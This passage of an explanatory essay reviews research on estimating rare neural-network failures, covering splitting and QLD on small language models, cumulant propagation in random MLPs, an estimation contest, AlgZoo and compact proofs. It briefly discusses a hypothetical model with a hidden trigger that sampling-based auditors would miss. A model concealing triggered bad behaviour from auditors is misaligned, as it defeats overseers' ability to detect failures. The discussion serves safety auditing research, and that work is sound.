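3. Give each copy 900 chances to make a small random move. The moves tend towards activations that are more likely under the fitted distribution, and the algorithm rejects any move that falls below the current level.
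4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the survival rates together.

Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels, since 0.4²³ is about 0.7 × 10⁻⁹. Without the random moves in the third step, the population would soon consist of copies of a few activations.

Other researchers had already used multilevel splitting to test image classifiers, whose inputs they could change by small amounts. Text doesn't allow this, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Activations are continuous, so Parulekar and Liu could apply the technique to them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related technique to a different problem, in which the prompt is fixed and the model's answers are random.

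The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from the probability under *D*. Some of the activations that the algorithm reaches may not correspond to any possible input. The shape of the fitted distribution can also matter a lot. Parulekar and Liu used one with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and compared the two on 12 target tokens from the hexadecimal distribution in the two-layer model. Their method underestimated the probability at least a thousandfold for one token with the heavier-tailed distribution and for 11 with the normal distribution. The choice made much less difference on the two other input distributions they checked.

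### A different way of scoring

Parulekar and Liu object to Wu and Hilton's adjustment because it uses the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know and would be trying to estimate. The adjustment also hides the worst failure of importance sampling, which is returning zero when the search finds no failing inputs. It replaces the zero with a reasonable guess based on the true probabilities for other tokens.

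Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, scores the estimates as they are. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *p̂*, it is

*p*^(α−2) × ∫ (*t* − *p*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*, integrated from *p* to *p̂*.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. If we ignore ε, α = 1.5 penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low as much as one that is ten times too high, and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

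They used Wu and Hilton's models, distributions and true probabilities, but drew a new random set of 256 target tokens. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results. These were the average losses (lower is better):

| Method | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
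| Independent-token search | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| Metropolis–Hastings search | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Both activation methods now beat both search methods at every size. The bug fix may explain part of the change, but estimates of zero clearly matter. With α = 2 and Parulekar and Liu's choice of ε, returning zero for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ gives a loss of about 3 million. The huge losses in the table therefore depend heavily on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the comparison between QLD and splitting changed little, but the search methods' losses fell steeply as ε grew.

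Wu and Hilton correct for any consistent bias in a method's estimates, then test how much information the estimates contain. Parulekar and Liu test whether a developer could use the estimates directly. Search did better on the first test and worse on the second, which makes sense because search methods are often accurate when they find failing inputs but useless when they don't.

### How the penalty changes the winner

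Splitting did better than QLD when underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, although the two nearly tied on the two-layer model. The near tie was due to the hexadecimal distribution, on which splitting had a loss of 273 and QLD had 66. On the other seven distributions, the average loss was 19 for splitting and 52 for QLD. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, QLD did better at every model size.

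Parulekar and Liu explain that QLD tends to overestimate, which protects it from severe underestimates, the errors the loss penalizes most. The bias is large. With α = 2, QLD's average loss on the Python colon distribution in the one-layer model was 5.3, which is what a method would get if every estimate were about 550 times too high. Splitting's estimates are closer to the true values on average, but their errors vary more from token to token, and a few severe underestimates are enough to raise its average loss sharply.

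They conclude that developers should choose a method to suit their circumstances, and that cautious auditors may prefer one that overestimates. But a high score under the heavier penalty doesn't mean that QLD's estimates contain more information about the model. Suppose a method's estimates are 100 times too high half the time and 100 times too low the other half. Its average Itakura–Saito loss is 49. Multiplying every estimate by 50 reduces this to 3.9, even though the estimates contain no new information. Scaling up splitting's estimates might likewise improve its score under the heavier penalty.

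The right factor is hard to know without the true probabilities. A developer could measure it on tokens common enough to sample, and Parulekar and Liu tuned their own method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. But QLD overestimates more as tokens get rarer, so a correction learned from common tokens would be too small for the rarest ones.

Splitting did best on the rarest tokens. For tokens that appeared between 5 and 20 times in the 4.3 billion runs, its loss with α = 1.5 was about 18 at every model size, compared with 95 to 139 for QLD. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models. The true probabilities are least certain for the rarest tokens, but splitting still did better at all three sizes for tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, where the typical error in the true probability is at most 14%.

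The comparison also gave splitting far more computation. For each target token, it took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the search methods. It needed roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 2 × 10¹³ for the independent-token search. If that search used its full budget of 65,536 runs, one splitting estimate took as much computation as about 8 million ordinary runs of the model. Naive sampling with that many runs could start to measure probabilities around 10⁻⁶, though it would still be useless at 10⁻⁹.

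None of the methods is very accurate. Splitting's best average loss was 17, with α = 1.5. A method would get that loss if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110, though a few bad estimates can dominate the average. Running a method again doesn't help much. When Parulekar and Liu repeated their estimates five times, the results for each token were close together even when they were far from the truth, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Errors of this size might be tolerable for ARC's purpose, which is to distinguish a model with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ from one with 10⁻²⁰, but these experiments didn't test probabilities below 10⁻⁹.

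### Access to activations without an explanation

The results are weak evidence about whether estimating rare failures requires an explanation of the model, because none of the methods uses one. An audience member asked Hilton why QLD counted as white-box when it seemed to use only the model's outputs. Hilton replied that it works on the final hidden layer, just before the logits, and that the methods ARC hopes to develop would go much further in "exploiting the intermediate layers rather than just the very last layer".

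Parulekar and Liu's method uses activations from the same part of the network as QLD. Neither method describes how the earlier layers produced those activations. Both also learn what activations look like from a sample of inputs and assume that other inputs are similar, so neither is mechanistic by the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) definition. ARC calls QLD only "an early proof of concept" for estimates based on a presumption of independence.

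Both methods would probably miss a hidden trigger. If the three neurons in Hilton's 2032 example affect the output only when they all fire together, and this never happens on the sampled inputs, the final activations will contain no trace of the bad behaviour. Neither fitting a distribution to those activations nor recombining them can reveal it. An estimator would have to examine the earlier layers, where the three signals combine.

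Wu and Hilton's result therefore neither refutes nor supports ARC's theory. At the time, the best practical methods on ARC's own benchmark were searches for failing inputs. These searches often found none, even in tiny models where there was no reason to expect concealment. Those zero results, which Parulekar and Liu emphasise, are modest evidence for one of ARC's premises. But the searches were fairly simple and had small budgets, so stronger ones might have succeeded.

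The benchmark is also very different from the failures that worry developers. Its inputs are random strings, and its rare event is a single token, which a developer could block with a simple filter. Catastrophic behaviour would more likely involve a long answer or a series of actions. Parulekar and Liu caution that nobody has tested whether their results hold for modern models, which are much larger.

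Hilton said that ARC has "not demonstrated" the matching sampling principle in realistic transformers. Training gives a model a lot of structure, which a mechanistic method has to find and use to compete with sampling. After these experiments, ARC turned to even simpler networks with random weights, which have no learned structure.

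## Has analysing the weights ever beaten sampling?

Analysing the weights has beaten sampling, but so far only in networks with random weights, and mainly when the network is wide compared with its depth. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reoriented its research around the single goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding a neural network's outputs. The clearest success is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026). (Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of Wu and Hilton.) Their algorithms estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs, and can be hundreds of times more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation.

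### The task

The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest common kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU to each result. Every layer has *n* neurons, where *n* is the network's width. Wu and colleagues draw the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, a common starting point for training. Each input to the network consists of *n* independent draws from the standard normal distribution.

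The task is to use the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over all such inputs. Nearly all of the extensive theory about random networks averages over the choice of weights. This doesn't help here because that average is zero for every output by symmetry, while a particular network's average output over inputs is generally not zero.

Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reduce the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimate and the true value) to ε². Each run takes about *n*² operations per layer, so for a fixed number of layers the total time is proportional to *n*²/ε².

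### Cumulants

The new algorithms extend covariance propagation, which describes each layer's activations by their means and covariances and treats them as normally distributed. The basic idea dates back to at least 1999, when Frey and Hinton published formulas for passing a normal distribution through ReLU. But ReLU's outputs aren't normally distributed. Covariance propagation ignores the difference, which can be measured with a series of numbers called cumulants.

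The first cumulant of a quantity is its average, and the second cumulant of a pair is its covariance:

κ[*X*] = E[*X*]

κ[*X*, *Y*] = E[*XY*] − E[*X*] E[*Y*]

Rearranging the second line gives E[*XY*] = κ[*X*] κ[*Y*] + κ[*X*, *Y*]. The first term on the right puts *X* and *Y* in separate groups, and the second puts them together. The same rule defines all the higher cumulants. Each way of dividing *k* quantities into groups contributes the product of the groups' cumulants, and the average of the product of all *k* quantities is the sum of these contributions. The *k*th-order cumulant is therefore what is left of that average after subtracting every term built from lower-order cumulants.

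Every cumulant of a normal distribution beyond the second is zero. After a standard normal quantity passes through ReLU, its third cumulant is 0.33, but covariance propagation would treat it as zero.

This omission matters most for rare events. Suppose a quantity has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.2. Including the third cumulant raises the estimated probability of exceeding 2 from 2.3% to 2.8%, but it about triples the estimated probability of exceeding 4, from 0.003% to 0.01%.

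### Passing them through the network

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, calculates the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before. The user chooses *K*, the highest order to track. With *K* = 2 the method is a form of covariance propagation. It has four steps:

1. Start with the input distribution. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all other cumulants are 0.
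2. Multiply by the weights. The covariances Σ become *W*Σ*W*ᵀ, as in covariance propagation, where *W* is the table of weights. The means need one copy of *W* instead of two, the third cumulants need three, and so on.
3. Apply the activation function. The algorithm replaces the function with a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials whose first few terms approximate it as closely as possible for normally distributed inputs. A formula then gives the new cumulants as a sum of terms, each built from the old cumulants and the coefficients of the series. The algorithm keeps only the terms that matter most.
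4. Repeat the second and third steps for each layer. At the output, report the first cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

The second step is exact, so new errors arise only in the third. These errors are small in wide networks because each weighted sum combines many neurons, and by the central limit theorem such a sum is nearly normal even if its terms are not. Wu and colleagues prove that the higher cumulants shrink as the width grows. The mean squared error from stopping at order *K* is proportional to 1/*n*ᴷ.

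None of these steps relies on unseen inputs resembling seen ones, so the method is mechanistic in ARC's sense. It also doesn't need a separate explanation of the network, because random weights have no learned structure to describe. The algorithm can therefore treat everything it leaves out as noise.

### Repeated neurons

The simplest version of this method doesn't work, because dropping terms in the third step causes large errors whenever the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant. With *K* = 2, the formula for the covariance of two neurons *i* and *j* after the activation function φ is

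Cov[φ(*Zᵢ*), φ(*Zⱼ*)] = *a*₁*b*₁*c* + *a*₂*b*₂*c*²/2 + *a*₃*b*₃*c*³/6 + …

Here *c* is the covariance of the two neurons before the activation function, and the *a*s and *b*s are the Hermite coefficients of φ for each neuron.

Two different neurons typically have a covariance *c* of around 1/√*n*, or 1/16 at a width of 256, so its higher powers are small. For ReLU and inputs with variance 1, the first term alone is within 2% of the true answer, and the approximation improves as the width grows. But if *i* and *j* are the same neuron, *c* is that neuron's variance, which stays around 1 however wide the network is, so the later terms still matter. In that case, the first term gives a variance of 0.25 after ReLU, while the true figure is 0.34.

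Wu and colleagues therefore treat repeated neurons separately. They expand the powers of the activation function as well as the function itself. Expanding the square gives the average of φ(*Z*)², from which the algorithm can calculate the variance directly. If *K* is odd, they also track the sum of the next-order cumulants in which every neuron appears in pairs. With *K* = 1, this is the sum of all the variances. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

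Higher orders also involve very large tables. A layer of 256 neurons has 256³ third cumulants, or nearly 17 million. A "factorised" version of the algorithm builds this table from smaller ones with about *n*² entries. It gives the same answer and, in wide enough networks, reduces the computation by a factor proportional to *n*.

### The theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order *n*²/ε², which matches sampling. They also prove that the factorised algorithm takes time of order *n*/ε² when ε² is no larger than about 1/*n*², which makes it faster than sampling by a factor of *n*.

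When *K* = 2, the algorithm takes about as long as *n* runs of the network and has a mean squared error of about 1/*n*². Sampling would need *n*² runs to do as well. For a network of width *n* = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, the algorithm is therefore as accurate as a million samples but takes only as much computation as 1,000.

The proof has several conditions. The weights must be independent normal draws, and the guarantee covers the average error over such networks, so the estimate could be badly wrong for a few of them. The activation functions must be polynomials, which rules out ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof with more work. The required error can't shrink faster than some fixed power of the width. Most importantly, the number of layers stays fixed while the width grows. The constants hidden in "of order" can depend on depth, so the theorem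 doesn't establish how wide a network with a given number of layers must be before the advantage appears.

This leaves the matching sampling principle unproven even for random networks. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can keep up with sampling as the number of layers grows, or as the required error approaches zero in a network of fixed width. Sampling can always reach a smaller error with more runs, but in narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes makes the estimate worse.

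### Results at width 256

The experiments used ReLU, which the proof doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues tested values of *K* from 1 to 4 and measured the true averages by running each network about 17 billion times. They compared the factorised algorithms with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations.

In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the algorithms' mean squared error was roughly 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the test inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10, far less than the gains from analysing the weights in the shallower networks. Results were similar when GELU or tanh replaced ReLU as the activation function.

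Depth makes mechanistic estimates less accurate because each layer passes its errors on to the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows like (*L*/*n*)ᴷ, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 4 with *K* = 2 and by 8 with *K* = 3. Sampling doesn't have this problem because its accuracy depends on the number of runs, not the number of layers. Wu and colleagues think a better mechanistic algorithm could avoid it too, but they haven't found one.

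In networks with two hidden layers, the algorithms still beat sampling on running time, but generally by less than on operation counts. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to unoptimised code and expect more engineering to fix it. Their operation counts assume an efficient way of handling symmetric tables that the code doesn't have.

### A rare event in a random network

Wu and colleagues ran a separate test of rare events, because an average output is not a failure probability. They took networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The function's average is the probability that its input exceeds 3. This probability varied over many orders of magnitude across the random networks they tested.

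Cumulant propagation with *K* = 3 used about as much computation as *N* = 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling that many times works reasonably well for probabilities well above 1/*N*, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Below that, it is worse than guessing zero. If the true probability is a hundredth of 1/*N*, sampling will nearly always return zero and will otherwise overestimate at least a hundredfold. Its root-mean-square relative error is about 1,000%, compared with 100% for always guessing zero.

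At the same probability, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 6 million runs to be as accurate, which is about 1,100 times as much computation. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every alternative until the probability fell to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/*N*. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

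Two of the alternatives show why cumulant propagation did well. Both used sampling to measure the distribution of the final neurons' inputs, then extrapolated to values above 3. The first measured only the mean and variance and assumed a normal distribution, much like the Gaussian Logit Difference method that Wu and Hilton had tested on language models. The second also measured the third cumulant and was more accurate. Cumulant propagation was more accurate still, because it could calculate the third cumulants from the weights better than sampling could measure them.

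This is the most direct evidence so far that analysing weights can estimate rare events that sampling misses. But the event suits the method, because it occurs when a sum of many small contributions happens to be unusually large, and a few cumulants describe the tail of such a sum well. The 2032 model in Hilton's talk would instead fail because training had connected three particular neurons to the bad behaviour. The method also stopped being useful at probabilities of around 10⁻⁸, and ARC ultimately wants to estimate far smaller ones.

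### Training without samples

ARC hopes eventually to train models against such estimates, and cumulant propagation makes this possible in principle because its estimates change smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues tried it on a small distillation problem, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16, the student had width 8, and both had four hidden layers. One student learned from cumulant propagation's estimates with *K* = 2. Another learned in the ordinary way from batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much computation per step.

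Both students learned, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the student's weights are no longer random once training begins, so the method's guarantees no longer apply. Second, errors from random batches tend to cancel over many steps, whereas cumulant propagation may make the same error every time.

The experiment shows that a network can learn from estimates of its loss without seeing any sampled inputs. But the experiment included no rare failure for the student to avoid, so it doesn't test the main benefit ARC hopes for.

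### Products of random conditions

ARC has also studied problems simpler than neural networks. One is estimating the probability that a random point lies in all of several half-spaces, where a half-space is the set of points on one side of a flat boundary. This probability is the average of a product of scores, one for each half-space, which are 1 if the point lies in that half-space and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of any failure that requires several conditions at once can be written the same way. ARC reports that it has developed fairly general mechanistic methods for estimating averages of random products, and that they are competitive with sampling. This is a weaker result than the one for wide networks, because a method that is competitive with sampling doesn't necessarily beat it.

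### An open contest

ARC's researchers chose the baselines in their own experiments, and a stronger sampling method might have done better. In late May 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd opened the problem to everyone through the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, which allowed any method, including sampling. When it announced the contest, ARC said it wanted whichever algorithm performed best, but strongly expected the best possible one to avoid sampling entirely.

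An entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and must estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, so the contest doesn't measure how well a method estimates rare events. AIcrowd calculates the score by multiplying the mean squared error by the share of the computing budget that the entry used, or by a minimum share if the entry used less. Lower scores are better. The prizes depend on a final test with networks that no entrant has seen.

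### Phase 1: sampling ahead

The networks in Phase 1 had 32 layers and a width of 256. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of entrants' published methods, reports that the best results came from sampling with variance reduction, which means choosing the test inputs so that their errors partly cancel.

The most successful version uses a special property of these networks, which is that doubling the input doubles the output. An entrant can therefore calculate the effect of the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. At least four teams used the same set of 66,048 evenly spread directions instead of random ones. One participant proved that, in an idealised version of the problem, no other fixed set of that size or smaller could do more than about 0.02% better without using negative weights. Further progress would have to come from other sources, such as adapting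 the inputs to the particular network.

Cumulant propagation did badly at this depth. One participant found that with *K* = 3, successive doublings of the depth multiplied the error by 3.1, then 7.9, then 11.8. Under the conjecture of Wu and colleagues, each doubling would multiply it by 8. With *K* = 4, the program ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes an entry that improved on the method of Wu and colleagues by changing how it simplifies each layer and by fitting some constants to data. The team acknowledged that the entry did not do very well, and it scored about 18 times worse than the team's sampling entry.

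The table compares these results with covariance propagation, which the organisers supplied as an example. Its score comes from another participant's account, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*.

| Phase 1 entry | Main method | Score (units of 10⁻⁸, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | Weight analysis | 662 |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | Weight analysis with fitted constants | 165 |
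| The grader's plain sampling | Sampling | 65 |
| Team Puffi's sampling entry | Sampling with corrections from the weights | 9.1 |
| Leader after the final rescoring | Undocumented | 1.8 |

Team Puffi's sampling entry had the best valid score among the documented methods in the survey, and it relied partly on weight analysis. The team calculated the expected average activations in the ninth layer, compared them with its samples, and used the difference to correct the final estimate, which reduced the error by 17.6%. Several other teams used the weights to identify neurons that were almost always off and skipped them to save computation. These entries still depended on running the network, but they were not purely black-box.

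We know much less about the top of the leaderboard. Two entries once had scores far better than any published method could explain, but both disappeared in a final rescoring, without a technical explanation. The new leader's score was about five times better than Team Puffi's, but its method was also undocumented. We can therefore be most confident that sampling won among the published methods. The organisers, who receive every entry's code, gave the claim some wider support when they reported that the best-performing methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

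Tracking a layer's statistics may still be a sound approach. One participant replaced the estimated means and covariances with their true values at every layer and found that the resulting estimate would have scored about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than any documented entry. No entrant could do this in the contest, because getting the true values requires an enormous number of samples. But the finding suggests that much of the problem was errors building up over 32 layers.

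### Phase 2: weight analysis ahead

For Phase 2, the organisers increased the width to 1,024 and reduced the depth to 16 layers. They say in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that they did this to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 therefore tests whether weight analysis wins where the theory predicts it should, and is not a neutral contest between weight analysis and sampling.

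*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reports that analysing the weights beat sampling by a factor of roughly 200. 504aldo is a one-person team that was in about tenth place in September. Its entry, based on third cumulants, scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, compared with about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for plain sampling. Part of the improvement came from using less computation. The entry used only a quarter of the budget, and its mean squared error was about 56 times smaller than sampling could achieve with the full budget.

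Better sampling probably couldn't match 504aldo. In Phase 1, the best documented sampling entry improved on plain sampling about sevenfold. The same improvement in Phase 2 would still leave 504aldo about 30 times ahead. Even simple covariance propagation scored three times better than plain sampling.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from adding third cumulants to covariance propagation, which reduced the mean squared error by a factor of almost 90. A rough treatment of the fourth cumulants halved it again. The published algorithm with *K* = 3 would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget, so 504aldo's entry instead keeps a separate record of the departure from normality that each layer adds, and simplifies the older records as they pass through later layers. Dropping the older records instead raised the error sharply.

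The entry also depends on fitted constants. It approximates the fourth cumulants by multiplying the covariances by one number per layer, which 504aldo derived from eight public networks. Nobody has explained why this works. This part does not sample the network under test, but it may not count as mechanistic by ARC's strict definition because it generalises from those eight networks.

These are a participant's own figures, partly from the public leaderboard and partly from tests on a few networks. The leaders in September were more accurate than 504aldo and used less computation, and 504aldo didn't know how they did it. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and one participant expected the organisers to announce the winners on 15 November. The organisers do not appear to have published final results by early December.

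### Why the shape of the network matters

The two phases gave entrants almost the same computing budget relative to the size of the network, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs in each case. The difference in shape was much larger. If the error of cumulant propagation depends on depth divided by width, as Wu and colleagues conjecture, this ratio should predict which approach does better:

| Width | Layers | Depth ÷ width | Result |
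|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | Weight analysis about 1,000 times better |
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | Weight analysis 10 to 100 times better |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | Weight analysis about 200 times better (Phase 2) |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Weight analysis falls behind at *K* = 4 |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Sampling better among documented methods (Phase 1) |

The pattern fits well, although the rows don't all measure exactly the same thing. Moving from the Phase 1 shape to the Phase 2 shape divides the ratio by eight. Under the conjecture with *K* = 3, this should divide the error by 8³, or 512.

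Another participant compared a basic form of weight analysis with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths. According to the survey, sampling caught up with weight analysis before 24 layers at a width of 64, at around 32 layers at a width of 256, and at 48 layers or more at a width of 1,024. At the exact shape used in Phase 1, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Which approach wins depends on the computation budget as well as the network's shape. This comparison allowed only two runs per unit of width, or 512 runs at a width of 256. The contest, which sampling clearly led, allowed over 100 times as many. Sampling becomes more accurate with more runs, while an analysis at a fixed order gives the same answer however much computation remains. To use a larger budget, the analysis has to track higher-order cumulants, which may not make it more accurate in a deep, narrow network.

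When an event is too rare to appear in the samples, a few thousand more runs are unlikely to help, so even a rough analysis of the weights can be better than sampling. But the probability of a rare event depends more on the higher cumulants, which are the hardest to calculate accurately in deep networks. The test at width 256 had only four layers, and the contest measured only averages, so neither shows whether analysis would beat sampling for rare events in a network with 16 or 32 layers.

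## Can the approach work on trained models?

ARC's kind of analysis has matched or beaten sampling on a few trained networks, but only ones with 32 parameters or fewer. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training, and large language models have billions of them. When AIcrowd announced its contest on random networks, it described white-box methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

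### What training adds

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains why the method of Wu and colleagues depends on random weights. Cumulant propagation ignores the cumulants that involve many neurons at once. These are small in a wide random network, but training can make some of them large.

Suppose ten neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training has connected them so that the product of all ten is always +1. Any nine of them still behave like independent coin flips, so every cumulant of nine or fewer different neurons is zero. An algorithm that tracked cumulants only up to the fourth order would treat all ten as independent and estimate the average of their product as 0 instead of 1. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, far too many to check, but an explanation of the network could include which group matters.

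ARC calls this extra information "advice" and hopes to update it at every training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which the random network is the base case and updating the advice is the inductive step. ARC has so far completed part of the base case.

The advice could describe a more structured probability distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical random draw from it. An estimator could then treat anything about the weights that the description leaves out as noise. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a model might start by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The model's behaviour would then depend on the result, and a good description of the weights might reveal nothing useful about that result.

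### Training only the second layer

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center reported partial progress on a simple trained network with one very wide hidden layer and a single output. The weights leading into the hidden layer stay random, and training changes only the weights leading out of it, so everything the network learns is in one list of numbers.

ARC set itself two problems. The first is to find an estimator that, for every setting of the trained weights, does at least as well as sampling on average over the random weights. The second is to produce the explanation this estimator needs from a full record of training, in time proportional to the length of that record.

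ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to solve the first problem, because the trained weights could make high-order cumulants the largest ones. Its alternative has three steps:

1. Approximate the network's output, before the final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation consists of tables of this polynomial's coefficients.
2. Calculate the cumulants of the output from the tables, using a formula with infinitely many terms.
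3. Use those cumulants to estimate the average after the final activation function.

The tables fit within the permitted length of an explanation if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator has to compete with. ARC believes an algorithm could learn the tables alongside training. The second step was still unsolved. Brute force can approximate the infinite sum in the time allowed if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but ARC had only part of the faster method needed for a layer that is merely large.

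ARC describes this as a narrow setting and wasn't sure that a finished algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice. The next steps would be to train both existing layers and to add more layers.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC published it as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand large models completely. ARC has studied one family of these networks for far longer than the others. This family consists of recurrent networks trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of random numbers. They process one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons with the same weights at every step.

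| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

In a sequence of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network compares the two numbers by calculating a score. Its weights divide all possible pairs into six regions, each with its own linear formula for the score. In four regions the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two, it multiplies the two numbers by constants that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the numbers are almost the same. The size of the mismatch implies an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured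 rate.

This calculation took a handful of operations, while measuring the same rate to within 10% by sampling would take about 1.3 million runs. The calculation is therefore an example, though a very small one, of estimating an uncommon failure in a trained network from its weights. But people did the analysis by hand, region by region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

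ARC also uses a method it calls surprise accounting to check whether an explanation is complete. Each fact about the weights that had a 50% chance of being true counts as one bit of surprise. The explanation of the 10-parameter network totals 40 bits, with 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the regions where the answer is always right, and 22 for the two near-equalities. Training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to find such weights, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

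For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and it thinks it "more-or-less" understands this network. Neither approach is practical for the 432-parameter network, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. One neuron holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. A third holds the amount by which the latest number falls short of the largest so far, and two more do the same with one earlier number left out.

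Leaving out a number is useful because the maximum drops only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest. ARC used this principle to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that was 99% accurate. But the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, and most of the 11 that ARC couldn't explain are densely connected to the others. ARC also had no way to account for the errors in its approximate descriptions. Although it understood part of the network, it couldn't use that understanding to produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy.

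The sampling baseline is easy to run on this network, which fails about once in 21 sequences. With 10,000 runs, sampling would measure the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says a mechanistic method that matched sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC proposes testing any such method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

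Volunteers have since described more of the 432-parameter network's neurons, but largely by observing the network as it runs. Later in 2026, in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". One commenter replied that they had already calculated the 432-parameter network's accuracy exactly from its weights, as 0.953019, and that sampling gave the same six digits. Independent sampling would need about 200 billion runs to be that precise, so both figures may come from the same set of inputs. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that the method can replace sampling.

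### Compact proofs

A different line of work concerns proofs about trained networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned that anyone who understands how a network works should be able to prove more about it with less computation. ARC funded the project.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were 99.92% accurate on average. Each network gives every number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the number increases by one, then copies the number with the most weight.

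A computer can check all of the approximately 16.8 million possible sequences, which proves the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, and nearly all of them use the researchers' account of the network to avoid some of this computation. For example, they showed that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them.

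| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation to avoid most of those checks | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one trick based on the explanation | 2 million | 34.9% |

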